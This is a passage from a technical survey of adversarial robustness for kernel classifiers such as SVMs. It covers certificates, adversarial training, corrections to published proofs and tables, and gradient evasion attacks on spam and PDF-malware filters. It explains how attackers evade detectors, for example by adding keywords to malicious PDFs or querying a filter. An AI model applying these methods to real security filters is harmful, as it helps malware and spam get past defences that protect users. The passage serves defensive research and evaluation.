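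*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) provides another kind of guarantee, which does not use the function norm. It applies a technique from neural network verification that replaces exact numbers with sets sure to contain them. In the simplest version, these sets are intervals. Each feature becomes the range of values the attacker can give it, and interval arithmetic uses these ranges to compute an interval that contains every possible score. If every value in that interval has the right sign, no permitted perturbation changes the class.

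Suppose the input has one feature and starts at the positive one of the two training points above, with γ = 5, and an attacker can move it by at most 0.4. It stays within 0.4 of the positive point, so its similarity to that point is at least e^(−0.8) = 0.449. It also stays at least 0.6 from the negative point, so its similarity to that point is at most e^(−1.8) = 0.165. The coefficients are ±1.007, so the score is at least 0.29 and the class cannot change. Bounding each similarity separately in this way proves robustness up to 0.5 in this example, while the function-norm bound proves it only up to 0.239. The method is more conservative when the training points lie on several sides of the input, because its bounds assume the input can move toward all of them at once.

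### The theorem that equated inputs with features

Xu and colleagues extended their result on shared budgets to kernels by letting the attacker move the transformed training points and replacing ‖w‖* with ‖f‖ in the theorem. The result is exact only if no hyperplane in feature space separates the classes. The Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training points, so for that kernel the penalty gives only an upper bound on the damage.

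If a kernel always maps nearby inputs to nearby features, a small change to an input causes only a small change to its features, so a classifier that withstands all small feature changes also withstands small input changes. Xu and colleagues use this lemma to prove that support vector machines with a sufficiently flexible kernel approach the lowest possible error as the training set grows and the penalty slowly weakens.

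They also describe a kernel for which the lemma fails. It equals 1 when its two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise, so every perturbation, however small, moves the features by √2. On an input that is not in the training set, the classifier can only return the sign of b. Its test error stays at 50 per cent regardless of the penalty, although its training error can be arbitrarily small.

In an appendix, the same paper claims a stronger relation for kernels that depend only on distance and decrease with it. Let g(t) be the kernel value at distance t. According to the theorem, the highest score within an input budget of c equals the highest score within a feature budget of √(2g(0) − 2g(c)). Since the theorem covers every function in the space, including the negative of a given classifier, the same would hold for the lowest score. The function-norm bound would then be exact for every such kernel,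 including the Gaussian.

Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines" by H. Xu*, refute this with the single-point classifier whose weight vector is φ(x). At x its score is 1, the highest value a Gaussian kernel can take, so no input perturbation raises it. A feature perturbation in the direction of φ(x) does. Choose c, for example, so that the kernel has fallen to 0.5 at that distance, which gives a feature budget of 1. The attacker can then reach these scores:

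| | Perturbing the input | Perturbing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0 |

The counterexample is easy to check and shows that the theorem is false as stated. The proof wrongly assumes that transformed inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space. The space consists of weighted sums of transformed inputs and the limits of those sums, while with a Gaussian kernel the transformed inputs all lie at distance 1 from the origin. Half of the theorem still holds, namely that the feature attacker can do at least as much damage as the input attacker. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi add that the paper's other results are unaffected, since none of them uses the theorem. The proof about growing training sets relies only on the lemma.

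### Training against perturbed features

An attacker who can perturb the features is at least as strong as one who can perturb only the inputs, so training against the feature attacker also protects against input perturbations. The worst feature perturbation can be computed with a formula. Yadav and colleagues cite an earlier method of this kind by Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), which trains kernel support vector machines on a convex upper bound of the adversarial loss. To handle large datasets, Wu, Hu and Gu approximated the kernel with random features. These are randomly chosen functions, and the product of a function's values at two inputs equals, on average, the kernel value for those inputs.

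Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply the idea to regression with squared loss. The attacker may add any vector of length at most τ to φ(x), where τ is the feature budget (the paper writes δ). The largest possible change in the prediction is τ‖f‖, so the worst squared error has the same form as in linear regression, with ‖f‖ in place of ‖w‖*:

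(|y − f(x)| + τ‖f‖)²

Kernel ridge regression instead adds λ‖f‖² outside the squared error. The worst-case formula also extends to classifiers, where the same argument gives a robust logistic loss of log(1 + exp(−y·f(x) + τ‖f‖)), but Ribeiro and colleagues leave classification to later work.

Any input perturbation that moves the features by at most τ produces a permitted feature perturbation, so the worst loss over permitted feature perturbations is at least as large as the worst loss over those inputs. Training against either kind of perturbation is a convex problem in f, but a formula gives the worst perturbation only in feature space.

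The algorithm turns the new objective into a series of ordinary kernel ridge regressions. It uses the fact that, for positive a and b,

(a + b)² = the smallest value of a²/s + b²/(1 − s) for s between 0 and 1

The minimum is at s = a/(a + b). For example, with a = 3 and b = 1, s is 0.75 and the sum is 12 + 4 = 16. The paper prints the two shares upside down, as (a + b)/a and (a + b)/b, but these are both above 1 and the shares must add up to 1.

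Let a be the error at a training point and b the attack term τ‖f‖. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

- With the shares fixed, it fits a kernel ridge regression in which point i has weight (|y_i − f(x_i)| + τ‖f‖) / |y_i − f(x_i)|.
- With f fixed, it updates these weights and the ridge penalty, which becomes τ² + τ·(average absolute error)/‖f‖.

If a point has an error of 0.5, ‖f‖ = 4 and τ = 0.1, its weight is 1.8 and it contributes 0.0225 to the penalty coefficient on ‖f‖². The weighted squared error plus the penalty is 1.8 · 0.25 + 0.0225 · 16 = 0.81, which equals (0.5 + 0.1 · 4)². A point with an error of zero would get an infinite weight, so the implementation adds a small constant.

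Each fit requires factoring the n-by-n kernel matrix, which takes a number of operations proportional to n³. The algorithm usually needs only a few fits. An approximate solver would reduce the number of operations per fit to the order of n², but the experiments don't test this.

As in linear regression, a suitable budget does not depend on the amount of noise in the targets, because noisy targets increase the average error, which automatically raises the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues use error bounds to show that a feature budget proportional to 1/√n works well. On several regression datasets, their method with this default budget matched or beat kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

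The method can also combine several kernels, such as kernels with different length scales. The prediction is then a sum of functions f_j, one per kernel, and the attacker has a budget of τ in each feature space. The attack term becomes τ times the sum of the norms ‖f_j‖.

### A missing square in the table of input regions

To interpret a feature budget, we need to know which input perturbations it covers. Ribeiro and colleagues tabulate these regions for five kernels. For the Gaussian kernel, the table gives

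‖δ‖ ≤ √( (1/γ) · ln( 2/(2 − τ) ) )

The feature distance is √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²)), and requiring this to be at most τ gives τ² in place of τ:

‖δ‖ ≤ √( (1/γ) · ln( 2/(2 − τ²) ) )

The appendix shows where the square went missing. It expands the squared feature distance into kernel values but labels the result as the distance itself. The same error affects the entries for the exponential kernel, which is the Euclidean version of the Laplacian kernel, and for the Laplacian kernel with ℓ1 distance. For any τ below 1, the printed regions are too large and promise protection that the bound doesn't give. With γ = 1, the Gaussian radii are:

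| Feature budget τ | Printed radius | Correct radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.226 | 0.071 |
| 0.25 | 0.365 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

For the exponential and Laplacian kernels, the printed radius at τ = 0.1 is ten times too large.

The entry for the polynomial kernel (1 + x·z)^m has a different fault. The proof shows that every perturbation within the feature budget lies inside the stated region, but a guarantee needs every perturbation inside the region to be within the budget. With one input feature, x = 1, m = 2 and τ = 0.1, the region includes a change from 1 to 1.5, which moves the kernel features by 1.44, more than the budget allows. Only the entry for the linear kernel is correct as printed. These errors do not affect the main proposition, which defines the protected inputs directly by their feature distance, or the measured results, which come from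 attacks on the inputs.

### How well feature training protects inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues tested robustness on Abalone, a standard regression dataset for predicting the age of shellfish. The scores in the table are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2, 0.01 | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ∞, 0.01 | ℓ∞, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
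| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.52 | −0.16 |
| Features, default budget | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Features, τ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Features, τ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Inputs, ℓ2 attack | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.52 | −0.14 |
| Inputs, ℓ∞ attack | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 | −0.11 |

With a small feature budget, the model predicted almost as well as ridge regression when there was no attack, and much better under the stronger attacks. The larger budget of 0.1 gave the best result against the strongest attack but lowered the score without an attack from 0.57 to 0.38.

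Feature training also beat models trained on perturbed inputs, even under the kind of attack those models were trained against. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature objective is easier to optimise. The table supports this, because the input-trained models are barely more robust than ridge regression, which suggests that 300 passes of gradient training left them far from the minimum of their objective. The perturbation budget, given as 0.05 in the text but 0.1 in the table, may also have been too small. The comparison is therefore good evidence that feature training is practical, but weak evidence that its objective is better than a properly solved input objective.

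### Training against perturbed inputs

Yadav and colleagues think feature-space methods are often too conservative, and propose a way to train against input perturbations. They start from the usual min-max objective with a penalty (λ/2)‖f‖². The usual result that the best f is a weighted sum of kernels at the training points no longer applies, because the objective depends on the scores at the perturbed points, and those points depend on f.

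Their method replaces the loss near each training point with a linear approximation. A small perturbation δ changes the score by about ∇f(x)·δ, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. It changes the loss by this amount times the slope of the loss, ℓ′. Choosing the worst δ within the budget, as for a linear classifier, gives an approximate worst loss of

loss(y, f(x)) + ε · |ℓ′| · ‖∇f(x)‖*

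This depends on f only through its scores and gradients at the training points. Each partial derivative of f at a training point is, like the score itself, a dot product of the weight vector with a fixed vector in feature space. Any part of the weight vector at a right angle to all of these fixed vectors would increase ‖f‖ without changing any loss. The best f therefore has the form

f(x) = Σ α_i·k(x, x_i) + Σ β_i·∇k(x, x_i)

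where ∇k is the gradient of the kernel with respect to its second input, α_i is a number and β_i is a vector with one entry per feature. For the Gaussian kernel, ∇k(x, x_i) = 2γ(x − x_i)·k(x, x_i). This is zero at x_i but has a slope there, so the new terms can flatten the score around a training point without changing its value at that point.

The approximate objective is not convex, because |ℓ′| and ‖∇f(x)‖* both depend on f and their product need not be convex even where each factor is. In the earlier linear example with w = (3, −4) and a score of 5, the slope of the logistic loss is only 0.0067, so the approximation misses nearly all of the attack's effect on the loss.

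| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True worst logistic loss | 0.201 | 2.13 |
| Linear approximation | 0.030 | 0.054 |
| Approximation with the slope replaced by 1 | 3.51 | 7.01 |

With ε = 1 the attacker flips the prediction, yet the approximate loss is tiny, and larger weights would reduce it further. The approximate loss is also not convex in w. If we multiply w by a factor t, the loss rises from 0.693 at t = 0 to 0.738 at t = 0.1 and then falls to 0.054 at t = 1, which a convex function cannot do.

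A loss whose slope never exceeds a constant L is called Lipschitz. For two classes, Yadav and colleagues restore convexity by replacing |ℓ′| with L, which is 1 for the logistic loss. The objective under an ℓ∞ budget becomes the sum over the training points of

log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) + ε‖∇f(x)‖₁

plus the penalty (λ/2)‖f‖². The gradient depends linearly on f, so its norm is convex. For a linear score, ∇f(x) is simply w, and the new term is the ℓ1 weight penalty outside the loss. The method therefore inherits the pessimism of that penalty.

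For a curved score, the convex objective can also underestimate the worst-case loss. In the earlier example of two training points a distance 1 apart, with γ = 5, the Gaussian centred on the positive point is flat at its peak, so the slope there comes entirely from the other Gaussian and is only 0.068. Extrapolating from that slope puts the boundary about 15 away, when it is actually 0.5 away. At a budget of 0.5, the true worst logistic loss is 0.693, but the convex objective gives this point a loss of 0.347. With γ = 0.05, the estimated distance is 0.51, close to the true 0.5. The method suits budgets that are small compared with the length scale, and its loss is an upper bound only as long as the linear approximation holds.

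Yadav and colleagues find the minimum using the fact that ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ is the largest value of δ·∇f(x) when each entry of δ lies between −ε and ε. Their algorithm stores one such perturbation δ for every training point. At each step it draws a random batch of points, updates their α_i from the errors and their β_i from the stored perturbations, then moves each perturbation along the current gradient and clips its entries to [−ε, ε]. The update formulas omit the penalty on ‖f‖, which is equivalent to setting λ = 0, but the convergence guarantee covers only λ > 0.

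### The cost of the derivative terms

An ordinary two-class kernel classifier has one coefficient for each training point, while this method has d + 1. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, it needs about 47 million coefficients instead of 60,000. A matrix of kernel values and derivatives for all pairs of points would have about 2 × 10^15 entries, so the implementation computes only the rows that each batch needs, which keeps memory use proportional to n(d + 1). Each step still compares the batch with every training point. A kernel classifier must store its training points anyway, and the vectors β_i take up the same amount of space again, so the finished model is only about twice as large as an ordinary one.

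The derivation requires both the kernel and the loss to be twice differentiable. This rules out the hinge loss and the Laplacian kernel, which has a kink at distance zero. The measurements therefore compare neural networks with Gaussian kernel logistic regression.

With C classes and d input dimensions, the general solution has C(d + 1) coefficients for each training point, or 7,850 for ten classes and 784 pixels. But the approximate loss at each training point depends on the gradients of the class scores only through one weighted combination of them, so the derivative term needs just one direction in input space and one weight per class. This reduces the count to 2C + d, or 804.

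The compact form makes the problem non-convex again. The multiclass cross-entropy loss also has a bounded slope, so replacing the slope with its bound keeps the objective convex. But the sum of two solutions in the compact form usually needs more than one direction per training point, so the set of permitted solutions is not convex. The algorithm lets the coefficients leave this set and projects them back every few passes through the data, though it can only approximate the projection. Using all 7,850 coefficients would keep the problem convex but make it nearly ten times as large.

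## Gradient attacks on kernel classifiers, from spam and malware filters onward

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a kernel classifier, so measuring its robustness requires searching for that perturbation. The search methods came from computer security, where classifiers faced real attackers. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical example. In 2006, spammers began sending their text as images to get past filters that read only text. When filter designers added text recognition, spammers obscured the images with noise, and researchers responded with classifiers trained on visual features.

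### Attacks on linear spam filters

Many early spam filters used naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate email. An email's score is the sum of the weights of the words it contains, plus a constant, so the score is linear in yes/no features that record which words are present.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's designer. Each change to an email has a cost to the spammer, and each delivered spam has a value. The spammer looks for the changes with the lowest total cost that make the filter accept the email. Suppose a spam has a score of 2, and the filter delivers emails with negative scores. Adding "meeting", "minutes" and "attached" lowers the score by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which is enough. But if misspelling "cheap" lowers it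 by 1.5, the spammer needs only that change and "meeting". The designer then adjusts the filter to recalculate the probability that an email is spam, allowing for these alterations. The game ends after this one exchange, and the spammer is assumed to know the original filter exactly.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker has one spam and one legitimate email, and can submit others to see whether the filter blocks them. The attacker tries to evade the filter with the smallest total change, measured as a weighted sum of the amounts by which the features change. For a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker can get within any chosen percentage of that minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

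If each feature has a penalty per unit of change, the attack with the lowest total penalty changes only the feature with the highest ratio of absolute weight to penalty. This follows from the ℓ1 distance formula with penalties added. In the earlier example with w = (3, −4) and a score of 5, the attacker can reach the boundary by changing the first feature by 1.67 or the second by 1.25. If the second has twice the penalty per unit, changing the first gives the lower total. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can find each distance by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the boundary. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

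This halving doesn't work on yes/no features. If every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's method guarantees that the attacker makes at most twice the minimum number of changes to the spam. The attacker starts from the legitimate email and lists its differences from the spam. Each query tests whether the filter still accepts the email after the attacker undoes one difference or replaces two with a single new one. As long as the list is more than twice the shortest possible length, at least one of these steps will succeed.

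Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the query attack to any classifier with one convex class, where the straight line between any two points of the class stays inside it. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) lists linear classifiers and detectors that draw a sphere around normal data as examples. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary. If the malicious class is convex and the attacker measures changes by ℓ1 distance, the points at a given distance from the original attack form a shape with two corners per feature. If the classifier blocks all the corners, it also blocks everything between them, by convexity, so no evasion exists at that distance. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found an evasion. With 100 features, testing one distance takes at most 200 queries. Both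 classes of a Gaussian-kernel support vector machine can be non-convex, and then this argument fails.

### Descending the score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked any classifier whose score has a gradient. With malicious samples labelled +1, the attacker starts from a sample x₀ and solves

minimise f(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

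where d is a distance suited to the application. The attacker aims for the lowest score, because a defender could catch a sample just across the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly.

For a support vector machine with the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), the gradient is

∇f(x) = −2γ · Σ α_i · k(x, x_i) · (x − x_i)

The coefficients α_i are positive for malicious support vectors and negative for legitimate ones. A step against the gradient therefore moves the sample away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones, with the nearby ones counting most. A support vector with a coefficient of 1 contributes a slope of 2γr·e^(−γr²) at distance r:

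| Distance r | Slope, γ = 0.05 | Slope, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.00000004 |
| 5 | 0.143 | about 10^(−53) |

The score nearly equals the constant b far from all the training points. If b is negative, the classifier accepts everything in this empty region, so malware can evade it by looking unlike known malware. If b is positive, the sample has to come close to legitimate data to evade detection, but descending the score may instead take it into the empty region, where the search stalls.

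To avoid this, Biggio and colleagues add a term that rewards closeness to legitimate samples:

minimise f(x) − (λ/n) · Σ exp(−d(x, x_i)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples and estimates how densely they lie around x. λ now weights this term, and h sets how far each sample's influence reaches. Because the attacker chooses h, the density term can have a useful slope where the classifier's score is flat.

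A one-dimensional example with γ = 5 and b = 0 shows the effect. A malicious training point at 0 has coefficient +1 and a legitimate one at 4 has coefficient −1, so the boundary is at 2. At x = 1.5 the score is still positive, about 0.00001, and its slope is only 0.0002. With λ = 1 and h = 10, the density term adds a slope of 0.078 towards the legitimate point, about 400 times as large.

The algorithm takes steps of fixed length, so a small gradient does not shorten them, but the search ends when the objective stops falling appreciably. The printed stopping rule subtracts the old value from the new one, instead of the reverse, so it would end the search after the first successful step. The printed gradient of the density term is also wrong for the ℓ1 distance. It contains x − x_i but should contain only the signs of that vector's entries.

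### Digits and malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first attacked a linear support vector machine trained on 100 MNIST images of 3s and 7s. The attack could change the pixels of one 3 by a total of 5,000 brightness steps, an ℓ1 budget of 19.6. Without the density term, the classifier soon misclassified the image, which looked only slightly like a 7. With the term, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

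The main experiment concerned malware in PDF files. Each feature was the number of times a keyword occurred in a file, capped at 100, and there were about 100 keywords. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web, and split them at random into training and test halves five times. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only increase the counts. For each limit on the number of added keywords, from 0 to 50, they measured the share of malicious files that went undetected, with the threshold set so that 0.5 per cent of harmless files raised a false alarm.

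- The linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions, whatever the strength of its weight penalty.
- The Gaussian support vector machine followed a similar pattern but withstood the attack better. The density term made the attack considerably more successful against it at γ = 1.
- The neural networks, which had one hidden layer, seemed much more robust under plain gradient descent. Their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the search often stopped after a few steps. Adding the density term restored a path to the boundary and raised the evasion rate markedly.

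The attack on the linear SVM kept adding the same keyword, usually */Linearized*, until its count reached the cap. The exact ℓ1 solution for bounded inputs predicts this behavior. The density term only slowed this attack, because the sample no longer took the most direct route.

The neural networks therefore looked robust largely because the first attack was weak. The Gaussian machine's advantage over the linear one may also reflect a weak attack, since only the attack on the linear machine is guaranteed to be optimal.

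The experiment also included an attacker who did not know the trained classifier. This attacker collected 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target classifier, and labeled them with the target's predictions. They then trained a substitute classifier of the same type and computed the attack on it. Without the density term, evasion rates were only slightly lower than with full knowledge of the target. True labels worked about as well as the target's predictions, because the target classified almost all the files correctly.

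This setting still favours the attacker, who knows which keywords the classifier counts and which learning method it uses, and draws files from the same collection. Biggio and colleagues changed feature counts and argued that files with the new counts would be easy to make, for example by inserting comments or pages. As a defence, they suggested a boundary that tightly encloses the legitimate class, so that malware must resemble harmless files to pass, though they expected this to cause more false alarms.

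### Narrow kernels and vanishing gradients

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) studied how the success of gradient descent depends on the kernel parameter γ. They attacked Gaussian support vector machines trained on the MNIST and USPS handwritten digits and on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. They counted an attack as successful if the machine misclassified the input within 30 steps.

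They also proposed a way to predict the attack's result before running it. For each support vector, they measured the distance to the nearest support vector of the other class and checked whether it was at most 2/√γ. At that distance, the Gaussian similarity is e^(−4), or 1.8 per cent. If most of the opposing support vectors are farther apart than this, a sample has to cross a flat gap between the classes. The table shows the results for the MNIST digits 3 and 4.

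| γ | Success, 3 to 4 | 3s' support vectors within 2/√γ | Success, 4 to 3 | 4s' support vectors within 2/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 76.0% | 96.7% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| 0.05 | 53.4% | 61.7% | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| 0.125 | 14.8% | 0.3% | 11.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed between 99.5 and 99.8 per cent throughout, so it did not reflect the change. Attacks on linear machines always succeeded. On Spambase, raising γ from 0.2 to 100 cut the success rate of attacks that disguised spam as legitimate email from 41.8 to 13.3 per cent, with about the same accuracy at both values.

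The distance measure predicts attack success only roughly. For the USPS digits 0 and 1 at γ = 0.01, all of the 0s' support vectors were within the critical distance, but only 25.3 per cent of attacks on 0s succeeded. For the MNIST digits 5 and 7 at γ = 0.1, only 0.2 per cent of the 5s' support vectors were within it, but 41.8 per cent of attacks on 5s succeeded. Even a perfect version of the measure would predict how often one search method succeeds, not how far points are from the boundary. In the earlier example of two training points a distance 1 apart, the boundary stays halfway between them for every γ.

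### A better attack on the same classifiers

Han and Rubinstein's results show that the low success rates can be misleading. With ten classes, gradient descent on the top score fooled a machine with γ = 0.5 on only about 24 per cent of MNIST images. When they changed the objective to the ratio of the highest score to the second-highest, f₁(x)/f₂(x), the success rate rose to 100 per cent. The changes to the images were no larger on average than in the earlier successful attacks. The ratio attack also succeeded every time at the other values of γ they tried, from 0.01 to 10.

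A simplified case explains the difference. Suppose each class has one training point, x₁ or x₂, and its score is the Gaussian similarity to that point. The logarithm of the ratio is then

γ‖x − x₂‖² − γ‖x − x₁‖²

The ‖x‖² terms cancel, leaving a linear function of x. Its gradient points from x₂ to x₁ and never vanishes, however small the two scores are.

With γ = 5, training points x₁ = (0, 0) and x₂ = (4, 0), and a sample at (0.5, 1), descending the ratio f₁/f₂ moves the sample horizontally to the boundary at (2, 1), a distance of 1.5. Descending f₁ moves it directly away from x₁, and it reaches the boundary at (2, 4), a distance of 3.4. By then both scores are around 10^(−44), so most searches would have stopped long before. Using the difference f₁ − f₂ hardly helps, because the nearer training point dominates its gradient until the sample is almost at the boundary.

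The ratio attack has limits too. On USPS it raised the success rate from 38.2 to only 71.2 per cent, because the second-highest score was always negative there. For the same reason, it rarely turned other digits into a 0. Turning a digit into a 6 first, and then into a 0, doubled the success rate. With two classes and a single score, f₂ is −f₁ and the ratio is constant, so the attack cannot be used to check the results for the digits 3 and 4. Those low success rates may reflect some real robustness, but the experiment cannot show how much.

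Han and Rubinstein also tested attacks computed on a substitute machine, with the substitute and the target trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits. The target misclassified the altered image in 65 to 72 per cent of cases. It did so before the substitute in only 7 to 11 per cent of cases, so the attack usually had to push the image past the substitute's boundary first.

### Checking an attack without gradients

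The same problem soon appeared in research on defences for deep networks. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that a defence can lower the loss a particular attack achieves without lowering the true worst-case loss. They suggest asking whether an evaluation would detect adversarial examples if the model had them.

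Most of the robustness reported for published defences disappeared under stronger attacks. One defence for CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 75 per cent robust accuracy to below 10, and a denoising defence for ImageNet fell from 75 per cent to zero. An adversarially trained network stayed at about 47 per cent.

Some of these defences had gradient masking, the problem described earlier for a rescaled logistic regression. They contained steps that have no gradient, or random steps that make it unreliable. To get around this, Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method that Spall published in 1992. It estimates the gradient of the loss L from the model's outputs alone:

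estimate = [L(x + cΔ) − L(x − cΔ)] / (2c) · Δ

Here c is a small step, and each entry of Δ is randomly +1 or −1. Each estimate takes two model evaluations, regardless of the number of input features. The attack averages several estimates, takes a step, returns to the permitted region and repeats.

The average is correct because the random signs cancel. For a linear function with gradient (3, −4), Δ = (1, 1) gives the estimate (−1, −1), and Δ = (1, −1) gives (7, −7). The two opposite choices of Δ give the same estimates, so the average over all four is exactly (3, −4).

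A single SPSA estimate is very noisy when there are many features. With 784 equal weights, the noise in each entry is about 28 times the weight. Averaging 100 estimates reduces that to 2.8 times, and about 64 per cent of the entries then have the right sign. A step along those signs lowers a linear score by about 28 per cent of what an exact step would achieve, and takes 200 evaluations. SPSA is therefore slow against a model with reliable gradients, and testers use it mainly to check gradient attacks. If SPSA finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack was inadequate.

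Agreement between SPSA and a gradient attack does not rule out the failure that Han and Rubinstein found. SPSA measures differences over a finite step, so it can work where gradients are jagged or missing. But the score of a Gaussian kernel machine is smooth, so a small step gives nearly the same direction as the true gradient. In the example with the sample at (0.5, 1), SPSA would follow the same long route into empty space.

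### How testers proceed in 2026

Yadav and colleagues combine several of these checks. For images, they use AutoPGD, a white-box attack that adjusts its step size to avoid some of the failures caused by a badly chosen fixed step. They repeat the tests with SPSA and find no sign of gradient masking except in classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features.

Their closest counterpart to the early spam and malware tests uses a dataset of phishing websites, along with census and bank-marketing records. The attack, called CaFA, handles the restrictions on such data in three stages:

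- It collects the rules that valid records obey. Some come from the definitions of the features, such as which values must be whole numbers. It infers others from the data, including combinations of values that never occur together across two records.
- It perturbs each record with a gradient method that treats continuous, whole-number and categorical features differently.
- It checks the result against the rules with a logic solver and, if the record breaks any, changes some features until it is valid again.

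In the PDF experiment, by contrast, Biggio and colleagues used only one such rule, which they wrote by hand: counts may rise but not fall. Inferred rules cover more cases, but they depend on the sample. A rare combination may look impossible, and the attack would then miss records that a real attacker could submit.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were tuned for neural networks and might make kernel classifiers look more robust than they are. They think this is unlikely because kernel classifiers should have a smooth surface on which gradient attacks work well. But Han and Rubinstein's Gaussian machines were also smooth, yet gradient descent missed about three quarters of the adversarial examples that the ratio attack found. An attack based on ratios of class scores, or one that starts from legitimate samples of the other class, would test the assumption more directly.

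## Measured robustness of kernel classifiers and neural networks

Attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy. Researchers who used them to compare kernel classifiers with neural networks have reached conflicting conclusions. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found that the two kinds of model are fragile in similar ways, but Yadav and colleagues (2026) concluded that kernel machines are more robust.

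### A radial-basis-function network in 2014

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested a radial-basis-function (RBF) network on the MNIST digits. Each of the network's outputs is a Gaussian bump, high near a learned centre and close to zero elsewhere. A Gaussian kernel machine is a weighted sum of such bumps, one for each support vector.

Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked the network with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. They also tested it on 10,000 noise images, with every pixel drawn from a standard normal distribution, and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

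| Model | Error on attacked digits | Confidence when wrong | Error on noise images | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | no errors |
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |

The noise images have about three times the ℓ2 norm of a digit image. A linear score tends to grow with the norm of the input, so softmax regression is often confident about noise. The RBF network's basis functions are all practically zero that far from their centres.

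On unaltered digits, the network's average confidence was 60.6 per cent. The 2014 paper calls RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, but only in the sense that their confidence is low when they are wrong. By the usual measure, the network's robust accuracy is at most 44.6 per cent. It could be much lower, because the network's score is nonlinear and a single gradient step may not find the worst perturbation. Low confidence on errors helps if the system can refuse to answer. However, the attack was designed only to raise the loss, and an attacker who knew of a confidence threshold would look for errors with confidence above it.

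The RBF network also shared some of the other models' weaknesses. When it and the maxout network both misclassified a digit perturbed to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for softmax regression and the maxout network. With nine possible wrong classes, 54.3 per cent is far above chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues accept that the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model.

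They tried to build deeper RBF networks, but every version that resisted the attack had a high training error. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) returned to the idea and added a threshold below which the network rejects an input. These networks were slightly less accurate but resisted several attacks, and relatively few adversarial examples transferred between them and ordinary convolutional networks. Because this protection comes partly from rejecting inputs, the results are not directly comparable with robust accuracy.

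Wang studied linear and kernel classifiers without such a threshold. According to Yadav and colleagues, he tested support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels and found neither robust. His theoretical results suggested that the most accurate classifier is usually not the most robust one. He concluded that anyone who wants a robust classifier should aim for robustness directly, through the choice of model family or training objective.

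### Kernel machines and networks on small images

Yadav and colleagues test far more models. Their main experiments use three datasets of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, each with ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). The kernel models are ridge regression, logistic regression and support vector machines, with Laplacian and Gaussian kernels. The neural networks are fully connected networks with two to five layers, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and WideResNet-28-10 (a much larger one).

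The settings for each kind of model were chosen to give the highest accuracy on unaltered validation images, so any robustness in the ordinarily trained models is a by-product. The table gives percentage accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks with ℓ∞ budgets.

| Model | Fashion, no attack | Fashion, 8/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
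| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 1.0 |
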